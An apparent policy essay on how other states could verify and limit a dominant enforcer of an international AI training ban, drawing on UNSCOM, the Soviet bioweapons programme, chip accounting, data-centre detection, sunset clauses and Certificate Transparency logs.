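After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had lost the war and couldn't inspect anyone in return. UNSCOM depended on governments for experts, equipment and intelligence, as an international AI body probably would.

American intelligence agencies took advantage of this. The *Washington Post* reported in March 1999 that they had hidden listening equipment in the radio system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. For nearly three years they used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM. Much of what they heard was useful to military planners but had little to do with banned weapons. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, partly as an excuse for obstructing them, and the accusation was partly true.

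In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, hitting some of the security organisations that UNSCOM's inspectors had been investigating. Inspectors didn't return for almost four years. The body that replaced UNSCOM put its inspectors on the UN payroll and tried to accept intelligence from governments without giving any back. MIRI's draft agreement would instead have its technical body pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing.

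Powerful states have been much more careful about who inspects them. In 2009, the United States accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to nuclear sites and information. The US version excludes any activity of "direct national security significance" and lets the United States decide what qualifies. This exclusion doesn't hide a violation, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. The United States accepted inspections mainly to reassure countries without nuclear weapons that they weren't the only ones bearing the burden. Under an AI ban that applied to everyone, the same exclusion would make a secret exemption easy to hide, since any classified data centre could qualify.

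The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison, because it bans the weapons for all its members. The convention doesn't allow a member to refuse a challenge inspection, but a 1998 US law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad, so they would have to rely on analysis done in the United States.

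As far as the public record shows, no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, which took effect in 1997, though there have been occasions for one. After the nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the convention's inspectors to confirm what the poison was but didn't ask them to search Russian laboratories. A government that demands a search and finds nothing looks foolish, and it may face a search itself. Members may also have expected Russia to remove the evidence or refuse the inspection. A right to inspect the enforcer of an AI ban could go unused for the same reasons, particularly if the accuser depended on the enforcer for trade or protection.

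### What an inspector learns by accident

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) explains why even honest states resist inspection. A state must reveal enough to show that it is keeping an agreement, but not so much that a rival learns how to attack it. Often no amount of access satisfies both conditions. Suppose a rival has to see 60% of a country's military computing sites to be sure that none is training forbidden AI, but could plan a crippling attack after seeing 40%, so no agreement is possible. If better technology meant that the rival had to see only 30%, the two countries could agree on any level of access between 30% and 40%.

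Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their count, these cases make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq is the most striking case. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that it had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, yet it kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. The inspectors were asking about the same organisations that protected Saddam Hussein, and he had good reason to think their findings would reach the US Air Force. He also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

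Inspecting an AI data centre raises similar worries. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that someone checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Anyone planning a Protective Action could use a list of data centres and their power supplies to choose targets.

Daley thinks that better AI may make this worse. A government can store routine inspection data for years and later use stronger AI to extract military secrets from it. The inspected country therefore restricts what it hands over, which leaves doubts about whether it is cheating. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspection, which makes the inspected country more afraid of spying. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify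 a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientist's calculation of how many were enough. The treaty signed that year left underground tests legal.

Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that weak states should fear inspection most, because a strong inspector can act on what it learns. By contrast, a truly dominant enforcer could safely be very open, since nobody could exploit its weaknesses. If it still refused inspection, other states would have to ask why. It might answer that its lead depends on secrets, such as software flaws that only its hackers know about. That could be true, but a cheating enforcer could give the same excuse.

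### Checking without seeing

Privacy-preserving verification is meant to reduce the access inspectors need. The covers on New START's warheads were a simple version, and a guarantee processor's signed certificate is a more advanced one. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack and colleagues describe a system for whole data centres. It needs special hardware in each data centre to record what the chips do, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust. They think this could be ready within a few years if a serious effort were made.

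In such a system, the recording hardware could produce a short digital fingerprint of each piece of work and give the inspectors only that. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the data, but it would change if the owner later swapped in different data. The inspectors would then pick some pieces at random. The owner would send the code and data for those pieces to the trusted data centre, which would run them again, check that the fingerprints match and report only whether the work was legal. If 1% of the pieces were forbidden, a random sample of 300 would include at least one forbidden piece about 95% of the time.

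Few parts of an inspection system are ready for use against a hostile government. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says this doesn't prove that a whole system could keep a state's secrets. Ansari reports that software that recognises AI training from a chip's behaviour has reached 95% accuracy, but only when the owner cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. Ansari thinks inspectors should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, as the IAEA does, because tamper-proof equipment isn't achievable.

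These methods could make it easier for the enforcer to accept inspection of its declared data centres, including some military ones, but they reveal nothing about chips it never declared.

### A secret programme of 60,000 people

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme was the largest known secret exemption from an arms treaty. The country signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. By the time the convention took effect in 1975, the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation that developed germs for war. Historians and former officials estimate that the programme employed around 60,000 people by the late 1980s, at dozens of laboratories, factories and test sites. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could reportedly have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax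 within a year of an order to start.

Western governments had suspicions almost from the beginning. In 1975, American newspapers reported on suspect buildings, based on satellite intelligence. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused it of breaking the treaty, but some respected Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible, and the argument lasted more than a decade.

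The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. Even then, American and British officials complained privately. When they visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they saw suspicious equipment, but their hosts limited what they could examine and insisted that the work was defensive. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992. Later that year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, defected to the United States and gave a fuller account. An agreement on further visits collapsed before any Western inspector reached the Russian military laboratories.

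The convention had no inspectors, so the case is weak evidence of how well regular inspection works. It does show that satellites can prove little when the forbidden activity looks like a legal one from outside. A factory that grows anthrax looks like one that makes vaccines, and a data centre training a banned model looks like one running a legal chatbot. The convention's formal remedy was also useless here, because complaints go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

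In some ways, a secret AI project would be easier to hide than the Soviet bioweapons programme. It might need a few hundred researchers, and an accident during training wouldn't kill people nearby, as an anthrax leak from a failed filter can. But it would need large numbers of chips, which come from very few factories. The Soviet programme had no comparable bottleneck, since anthrax grows in ordinary fermenters.

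### Counting the chips

Inspectors could start with the chip factories' records. If a manufacturer made 5 million AI chips and inspectors have found 4.9 million at declared sites, they still have to account for the other 100,000. This method doesn't require anyone to recognise a secret building, but it depends on honest production records and on knowing where each chip went.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use figures from the research group Epoch AI to show how much public information can reveal. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unexplained, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. However, Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips, because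 it looked only for the largest buildings that house them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. An H100-equivalent is the amount of computing that one H100 chip provides. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. A worldwide ban would have more cooperation than those controls have had, but it would also have to deal with chips that went missing before it began.

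An enforcer could get chips for a secret site without smuggling them, by declaring them and later reporting some as broken, burnt in a fire or lost at sea. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and scraps 5% of them each year but reports 6%. It would gain 10,000 chips a year for the secret site, and the extra losses might look like bad luck. Inspectors could insist on collecting every scrapped chip and matching its serial number, but a fire could leave no serial numbers to match.

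Nuclear inspectors have faced such gaps for decades. In 2003 Japan announced that the records of its Tokai reprocessing plant were short by 206 kilograms of plutonium, enough for many bombs. It later corrected its calculations and reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. Nobody has shown that any of it was stolen. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, so inspectors could reasonably insist on much smaller gaps in chip records.

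The enforcer could also leave its chips in a building that everyone knows about. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. If the site is military and the enforcer has a national-security exclusion, other states might know the site's exact address and electricity consumption without learning what it is used for.

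### Looking for power and heat

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large cluster needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, puts the demand of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. Inspectors could search electricity records for a high load that hardly changes between day and night, and use infrared cameras to detect waste heat. But bitcoin mines and some factories also use power around the clock. According to Ansari, no published study measures how often a power-based search would raise a false alarm.

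The cooling equipment reveals a site of 10,000 H100s, which uses about 10 MW. The building needs only around 2,000 square metres, but it would have the cooling towers or large chillers usually found on a much bigger one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

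The table combines these figures with the earlier round-number speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. The last two columns give the time needed to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations and the 10²⁷ limit in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

| H100s at the site | Power | Appearance if nobody disguises it | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | A large industrial site | 3 hours | 4 months |
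| 10,000 | About 10 MW | A smallish building with far too much cooling | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | A building with chillers like a hospital's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |

A strict limit is therefore much easier to break in secret. A hundred chips in a container could exceed MIRI's limit in four months, and satellites wouldn't detect them. But that run alone would gain the enforcer little, because many existing models took more computing to train. To get well ahead of others, the enforcer would probably need an amount of computing closer to the top row, unless its researchers had found much more efficient methods.

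The large sites in the table will also become harder to see. Scher and Thiergart note that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. After five years at that pace, the computing that needs 130 MW today would need about 12 MW.

A government can also disguise a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not completely rule out a well-hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state with a nuclear navy might power a site without using the public grid. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Sensors would probably miss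 the heat except in shallow, calm water, but only a rich state could attempt such a project. Maintenance would be very hard, and satellites could spot the construction work, so Teague and colleagues expect cheats to prefer underground sites or disguised factories.

Inspectors would have other clues. Suppliers of cooling equipment keep sales records, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, suggests checking new data centres for hidden rooms. Staff can talk, as Pasechnik did. A sudden run of scientific or military successes might point to a secret model, but Baker and colleagues warn that this clue would come late if the owner used the model only for its own AI research.

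### How long could a project stay hidden?

Most published estimates cover how much computing a state could hide, with little on how long the secret would last. The most detailed come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and to raise the permitted level of AI together. This agreement is looser than a ban, but each country still has to find any chips the other has hidden.

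A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post by the group, quotes the post's main estimate. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group puts an 80% chance on that range and assumes that both governments do their part competently. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is a small share because the group expects the world to have far more than today's 20 million chips by the time of the deal. The figure doesn't account for the chance that the United States finds the chips later. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and are still very unsure.

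The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. This would give inspectors many years to find the project. However, the estimate assumes that the secret project has few chips and no great advantage in methods. At the table's speed, 1.5 million H100s would pass 10²⁷ operations in about eight days, so the project could complete very large forbidden runs long before the decade was over.

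Detection is only useful if it comes before the project succeeds. Suppose foreign intelligence services had an 80% chance of finding a given site within a year, and that the chance was the same every day. They would have only a 40% chance of finding it during a training run of 116 days, the "4 months" in the table. At 20% a year, the chance falls to 7%. The yearly figures are invented, and inspectors would have extra chances while the enforcer was building the site. But Daley seems right to warn that catching a cheat after it has trained and copied a model gives other states "information, not a warning".

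The Soviet case is a reason for caution about the annual figure. If a secret programme of that size had faced a 20% chance of decisive exposure every year, it would have had about a 4% chance of lasting 14 years. Either the Soviet government was very lucky or the real chance was lower, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

### When the enforcer is the best at hiding

The AI Futures Project's estimate assumes that China hides the chips and the United States looks for them. Other states inspecting a dominant enforcer would have weaker intelligence services than the United States and a more capable opponent than China.

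*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) offers a way to think about this, though it deals with secret nuclear programmes. It uses an index that is positive when the technology for detection is ahead of the technology for concealment, and negative when it is behind. The chance of detection is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.4 × index))

Inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting a secret programme at an index of 0, a 90% chance at 5.5 and a 10% chance at −5.5. The 90% figure is roughly the IAEA's target for detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material. The model then multiplies the rate at which states attempt secret programmes by the chance of missing one, and adds up the result over time. If one attempt is expected per decade, inspectors with a 90% chance of detection would miss an average of 0.1 programmes in ten years, and those with a 10% chance would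 miss 0.9.

Nobody has measured the index for AI, and the 0.4 comes from nuclear safeguards, so we can't use these numbers to predict anything about a hidden data centre. But the model shows that dominance lowers the chance of detection, and that an enforcer that knows this is less deterred from cheating.

The enforcer's search tools would also help it hide its own secret data centres. If it has a program that finds such sites in satellite pictures, it can check whether the program detects one of its own, then change the roof, move the chillers and run the program again until it no longer does. Other states could run the same kind of test with their own programs, but they wouldn't know how well the enforcer had to disguise a site to evade them, or whether it already had.

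Some states would depend on the enforcer for the intelligence they need to monitor it. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations and report them to an international body, as they do with nuclear weapons. Few countries have the satellites or spies to do this against a superpower. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite pictures that it had been supplying. An enforcer could do the same to a government that was using such pictures to look for violations on the enforcer's own territory.

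Inspectors would be more likely to gain access if they controlled something the enforcer needed. Under the key-sharing schemes for AI chips, other key holders could refuse to license the enforcer's declared data centres until it opened a suspected one. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could withhold equipment and new chips. These threats would restore some of the reciprocity that dominance removes, as long as the enforcer couldn't easily force its partners to give in or replace what they supplied.

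The timing of inspections may matter more than any of this. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Hidden chips also wear out, so the enforcer's secret stock would shrink if it couldn't replace them. Other states should therefore count the enforcer's chips, including those in military sites, before they give it the tools that would make it dominant. Even before then, Taiwan's government could require its factories to record every AI chip they ship and deposit copies of the record in several countries, where a future enforcer couldn't secretly change them.

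## Do expiry dates take enforcement powers back?

Other states could also lend the enforcer its powers under a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless they renew it. They could then take the power back by refusing to renew it, without having to prove an abuse.

### Who has to act?

A council can vote to end a power whether or not the power has an expiry date. The expiry date matters when members can't agree, because the power then lapses instead of continuing.

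Suppose a council of five states, including the enforcer, lets the enforcer make surprise inspections of foreign data centres. Every decision needs four votes. If the power lapses after two years unless the council renews it, the enforcer needs the votes of three other members to keep it, so any two can end it by refusing. If the power continues until the council votes to end it, the enforcer and one ally can keep it, because the other three don't have enough votes.

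| Votes needed for a decision | Supporters the enforcer needs if the power expires unless renewed | Supporters it needs if the power continues until ended |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Two others | Two others |
| 4 of 5 | Three others | One other |
| 5 of 5 | All four others | None |

With a bare majority, whether a power continues or lapses by default makes no difference unless somebody abstains. The default matters more as the threshold rises, and it determines the outcome when every member has a veto. Washington and Beijing each have a veto on MIRI's two-member Council, as in the last row. A permanent power would survive as long as either of them wanted to keep it, while a power with an expiry date, like the Director-General's 30-day emergency changes, needs both to agree to continue it.

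An expiry date does little to constrain an enforcer that can renew its own powers. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president, who holds the emergency powers, extends it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has extended it. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it. In 2019, both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed to override him.

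### Iraq and the reverse veto

An important decision by the UN Security Council takes nine of its fifteen members' votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq and set no end date. Lifting the ban required another decision, so any of the five countries with a veto could keep it in place. The international lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in a 1993 article, *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council*. He suggested that a resolution imposing sanctions could include a different voting rule for ending them.

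In 1991 the Security Council linked the ban on Iraqi oil exports to disarmament. But in 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that disarmament alone wouldn't persuade the United States to lift the sanctions. Two of the UN's humanitarian coordinators for Iraq resigned in protest at the suffering under the sanctions. In 2002 the Global Policy Forum, a campaign group, complained that the United States and Britain were using their vetoes to prolong them. After invading Iraq in 2003, those two governments wanted it to sell oil again. They proposed what an analysis by the Fourth Freedom Forum, an American group that studied sanctions, described as "an immediate end to UN sanctions", and the trade ban ended that May.

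*A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette, 2002) describes how the experience changed the Council's habits. By 2014, a twelve-month limit had become the most common arrangement, according to *Terminating Security Council Sanctions* (Boon, 2014). The United States and Britain had worried that time limits would let a target escape sanctions by meeting only some of the Council's demands. China, France and Russia replied that the Council could always renew the sanctions.

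But a time limit also lets any permanent member end sanctions alone by vetoing their renewal. In August 2023 the Council voted on renewing travel bans and asset freezes against people who obstructed Mali's peace agreement. According to the United Nations' *Veto by Russian Federation Results in Security Council’s Failure*, thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the text, so the measures lapsed. Russia said that Mali's government no longer wanted them. The United States suspected that Russia wanted to end the work of a panel of experts, which the same text would have renewed and which was reporting on Wagner, a Russian mercenary group active in Mali. A government with a hidden data centre would have a similar reason to let inspections lapse.

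When nobody objects strongly, renewal can become routine. Boon reports that the Council renewed its sanctions on Liberia in December 2013, although most observers thought they had achieved their original aims. The sanctions ended in 2016. She also found that sanctions against terrorism and the spread of weapons usually have no end date. An AI ban is more like these than like sanctions meant to end a civil war, so governments may resist time limits on enforcement powers.

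### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. The resolution that endorsed the deal therefore reversed the default. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, explains how this "snapback" works:

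1. A party to the deal notifies the Council of a serious breach.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on whether to continue the relief.
3. If that resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically.

Continuing the sanctions relief required nine votes and no veto (RFE/RL, 2025). Britain could therefore restore the sanctions by itself if it complained and then vetoed continued relief.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its limits on inspectors. On 19 September four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months by the same vote. Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported that the sanctions would return the next evening. Nine votes would have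 been enough to pass an ordinary resolution imposing sanctions, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

Russia and China said the Europeans had used the mechanism unlawfully. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, argued that they had skipped a 35-day dispute procedure, which had to fail before anyone could restore the sanctions. Britain's ambassador replied that the resolution required only a notification from a party that believed there was a serious breach. In 2020, the United States had faced a similar dispute when it tried to trigger the snapback two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members objected that it was no longer a party. So a rule that lets one state act alone doesn't remove the need for agreement, because others can still dispute whether that state has met the conditions.

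The three European governments gave notice when they did because the snapback itself would expire on 18 October 2025. Similarly, an enforcer with a month left on its right to sabotage suspected AI projects might act on evidence that it would otherwise have taken time to check.

A year later, the great powers still disagreed about whether the sanctions were in force. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that the Council never appointed the experts meant to monitor them, because appointing them required consensus. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate, though eleven members supported extending it. i24NEWS's *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran* (2026) says the sanctions remain in force. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security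 Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, Russia maintains that they ended with the 2015 resolution.

Russia had used its veto in much the same way in 2024 to end the work of the experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea, and those sanctions stayed in force too (*Mandate to monitor North Korean sanctions lapses*, Independent on Saturday, 2024). In both cases, only the monitoring had an expiry date. The same arrangement would be dangerous in an AI ban, because an enforcer with a veto could block the renewal of its inspectors' mandate while keeping its own powers. The agreement could prevent this by making each power end automatically when the mandate of the body overseeing it ends.

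### Section 215

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Section 215 let the FBI ask a secret court for orders to hand over "any tangible things", such as business records, for investigations of terrorism or spying. The section was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it several times, adding some safeguards in 2006 and changing almost nothing in 2010 and 2011.

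From 2006 the court also let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Section 215 to collect the telephone records of many millions of Americans in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long. The public and some of the politicians who voted on the renewals didn't know about this. In 2011 the government prepared a classified description of the programme for Congress, but the House Intelligence Committee didn't pass it on to the rest of the House. An expiry date can't produce a serious review if the people voting don't know how the power is being used.

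Former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. Section 215 was next due to expire in June 2015. Before then, a federal privacy board reported that it had found no terrorism case in which the records made a concrete difference, and an appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised the programme. The section lapsed for a day before Congress restored it in an amended form that ended bulk collection. Telephone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could request only those connected to a particular suspect. The deadline helped because Congress had to act, but without Snowden's disclosure Congress would probably have renewed the section unchanged again.

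In 2018 the NSA deleted the call records it had gathered under the replacement system, because companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive, and it closed the system early the next year. Section 215 then lapsed in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President Trump couldn't agree on a renewal. The FBI went back to an older law covering fewer kinds of records, but it could still use Section 215 for investigations that had begun before it lapsed.

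The NSA kept the older bulk records after the programme ended. It stopped searching them for intelligence in November 2015 but was required to preserve them as evidence in lawsuits, and said it would destroy them once it no longer had to keep them.

### How often do sunset clauses end anything?

American states have the longest experience with expiry dates. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 of them adopted laws that would close government agencies unless the legislature renewed them. In a 1990 survey, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that a dozen states had since repealed or suspended these laws. Texas kept its law and, in several hundred reviews since 1977, has abolished more than 90 agencies, though more than half of those passed some of their work to another body. The reviews have changed agencies much more often than they have closed them.

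Security powers seem even harder to end. Britain's Parliament rushed through the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, within days of the Birmingham pub bombings. The act was supposed to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for a quarter of a century, until a permanent law took over. Canada's Parliament let its anti-terrorism powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning expire in 2007, but brought both back in 2013. In a 2010 study, the legal scholar John Finn concluded that expiry clauses seldom lead to the careful second look that their supporters promise.

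Sunset clauses may also make new powers easier to obtain. In a 2015 paper, Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel found that bills in one American Congress were more likely to pass if they had a sunset clause. If treaties work the same way, governments could agree to give the enforcer a temporary power that they would have refused to grant permanently, and they might then renew it out of habit.

None of this gives a reliable estimate of how often expiry dates would end an AI enforcer's powers. State licensing boards are a poor comparison for intelligence agencies, and the terrorism laws are only a few well-known cases. But legislatures seem to normally renew powers that are due to expire, amend them after a scandal, and fairly rarely repeal them for good.

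### A long ban with short powers

An AI ban may need to last for decades if learning to control superintelligence takes that long, but not all the powers used to enforce it need to last as long. The treaty could prohibit large training runs indefinitely while giving each enforcement power its own expiry date.

Putting an expiry date on the ban itself would be riskier. When New START expired in February 2026, the binding limits on warheads ended along with the right to inspect. If a ban on training had a known end date, governments might stockpile chips and plan training runs to start as soon as it ended.

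However, an end date gives weaker states some leverage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, partly in return for the nuclear powers' promises to make progress on disarmament. Many countries without nuclear weapons have since complained that progress was too slow, but they can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. If the enforcer's special powers expired separately from the AI ban, other states could threaten not to renew those powers without endangering the ban itself.

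How long each power lasts could depend on how much harm it can do. A register of chips is fairly mild and becomes useless if it has gaps, so it might run for ten years at a time. Permission to read researchers' messages might last one year. Permission to sabotage a data centre could cover a single named site for a few weeks, so the enforcer would have to make its case again for every new target.

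Supporters of a ban have a serious objection to expiry dates. A power could lapse just as somebody was close to building superintelligence, and a forbidden project might time its training run for the gap. One veto could also block a majority that wanted to continue enforcement, as happened over Mali. When the UN's one-year arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea ended in May 2001, the two countries had a peace agreement, but the Arms Control Association pointed out that other states could now sell weapons to both. The UN can correct a mistake like that with a new embargo, but there may be no time for a second vote once somebody has built a superintelligence that nobody controls.

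Anyone who thinks a single lapse could kill everybody may see permanent powers as the smaller risk. But this objection is much stronger for some powers than for others. If permission to read researchers' messages lapsed, large training runs would still be illegal, inspectors would still visit data centres and the chip register would still exist. The danger would be much greater if all inspections lapsed at once.

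Governments could reduce the danger by staggering the expiry dates and voting on each renewal six months early. A power could also shrink instead of vanishing. For example, when the power to inspect smaller sites lapsed, surprise inspections could continue at sites with more than 10,000 chips. The council might allow one 60-day extension with three votes out of five, but any further extension would need the full four. States could still demand concessions as a deadline approached, much as key holders could with expiring chip updates, but they would have less leverage.

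As with the keys to AI chips, a threshold that guards against one abuse makes another easier. The two states that end a power by refusing to renew it might be worried democracies or partners in a hidden project. This suggests applying the strict renewal rule to the powers that are easiest to abuse, and letting a bare majority renew basic inspections.

### What the enforcer keeps

When a power expires, the enforcer loses permission to use it but not necessarily the ability. The NSA began collecting American telephone records in bulk in 2001 on the president's authority alone, and did not move the programme under Section 215 until 2006. When the section was about to lapse in March 2020, Senator Richard Burr, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that the president could do the same things under an executive order, without Congress or its safeguards. Whether or not he was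 right about the law, a dominant state could make a similar argument to an international council, and the council could not stop it from acting.

After ten years of inspections, the enforcer of an AI ban would also know where its rivals' data centres were, how they got their electricity and which of their engineers mattered most. Its hackers might have left hidden access in foreign networks while looking for forbidden projects. It could promise to delete its files and its narrow AI tools for hacking, but nobody could be sure it hadn't kept copies, and its officials would remember much of what they had seen.

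Some of this can be avoided if the enforcer never takes possession of the records. Under the 2015 reform, telephone companies held the call records and the NSA had to request them, so when the programme ended, the NSA lost access to any records it hadn't already requested. An AI agreement could leave inspection records in the inspected country, or encrypt them so that several governments must cooperate to open them. The enforcer's search programs could also be restricted to a shared data centre, on chips whose licences end with the mandate.

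The enforcer's knowledge would lose value at different speeds. A list of chips is out of date within a few years, and a software flaw becomes much less useful once the software's maker learns of it and owners install the fix. The agreement could therefore require the enforcer to tell software makers about every flaw it had used before its hacking mandate ended. The location of a power station that supplies a rival's largest data centre may stay useful for thirty years. Other states would have to decide whether to reveal such information before the first inspection, because the enforcer would still have it after its powers expired.

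## Does a duty to publish restrain the enforcer?

States need to know how the enforcer has used its powers to decide sensibly whether to renew them, so an agreement could require it to publish what it does. It might have to give reasons for each coercive act, such as a strike or a refusal to license a data centre, and record every use of a tool, whether or not anyone complained. It might also have to open its own AI projects to outside auditors.

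| Duty | Abuse it could expose | Who would find out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give reasons for each coercive act | An attack or sanction on a rival under a false pretext | Other governments and the public | Secret acts that nobody traces to the enforcer |
| Record every use of a tool | Unfair refusals, private approvals, searches of critics | Any state that reads the record, or a court if the record is secret | Acts the enforcer never enters |
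| Accept outside audits | A forbidden project inside a permitted one | The auditors and whoever appointed them | Projects at undeclared sites |

A full public record of surveillance would warn the people under investigation, so governments tend to publish only totals, as American agencies do for some kinds of search. Chip licences are better suited to a public record.

### How a public log works

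Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, already does something similar for the web. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the bank's web address to its public key. Companies called certificate authorities sign these files. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can sign a certificate for almost any address. In 2011 hackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued hundreds of false certificates, which helped somebody spy on Gmail users in Iran.

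The Certificate Transparency project describes how the logs make a false certificate visible:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority attaches the timestamps to the finished certificate. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
4. The bank, or a monitoring service, watches the logs for certificates that the bank never requested.

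The third step gives authorities a reason to use the logs, because the main browsers won't accept their certificates otherwise.

The logs are append-only, meaning their operators can add entries but can't secretly change or delete old ones. The log's software computes a short digital fingerprint of every entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing any old entry would change this top fingerprint. To prove that today's log still contains all of yesterday's, the operator supplies a few of the fingerprints in between. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the maximum number needed for a log of n entries as log₂ n, rounded up, plus 1, which is only 33 for a log of 2.5 billion entries.

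A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different readers. Readers can detect this by comparing top fingerprints, but Laurie and colleagues leave the details to other work and say that users must trust each log in the meantime.

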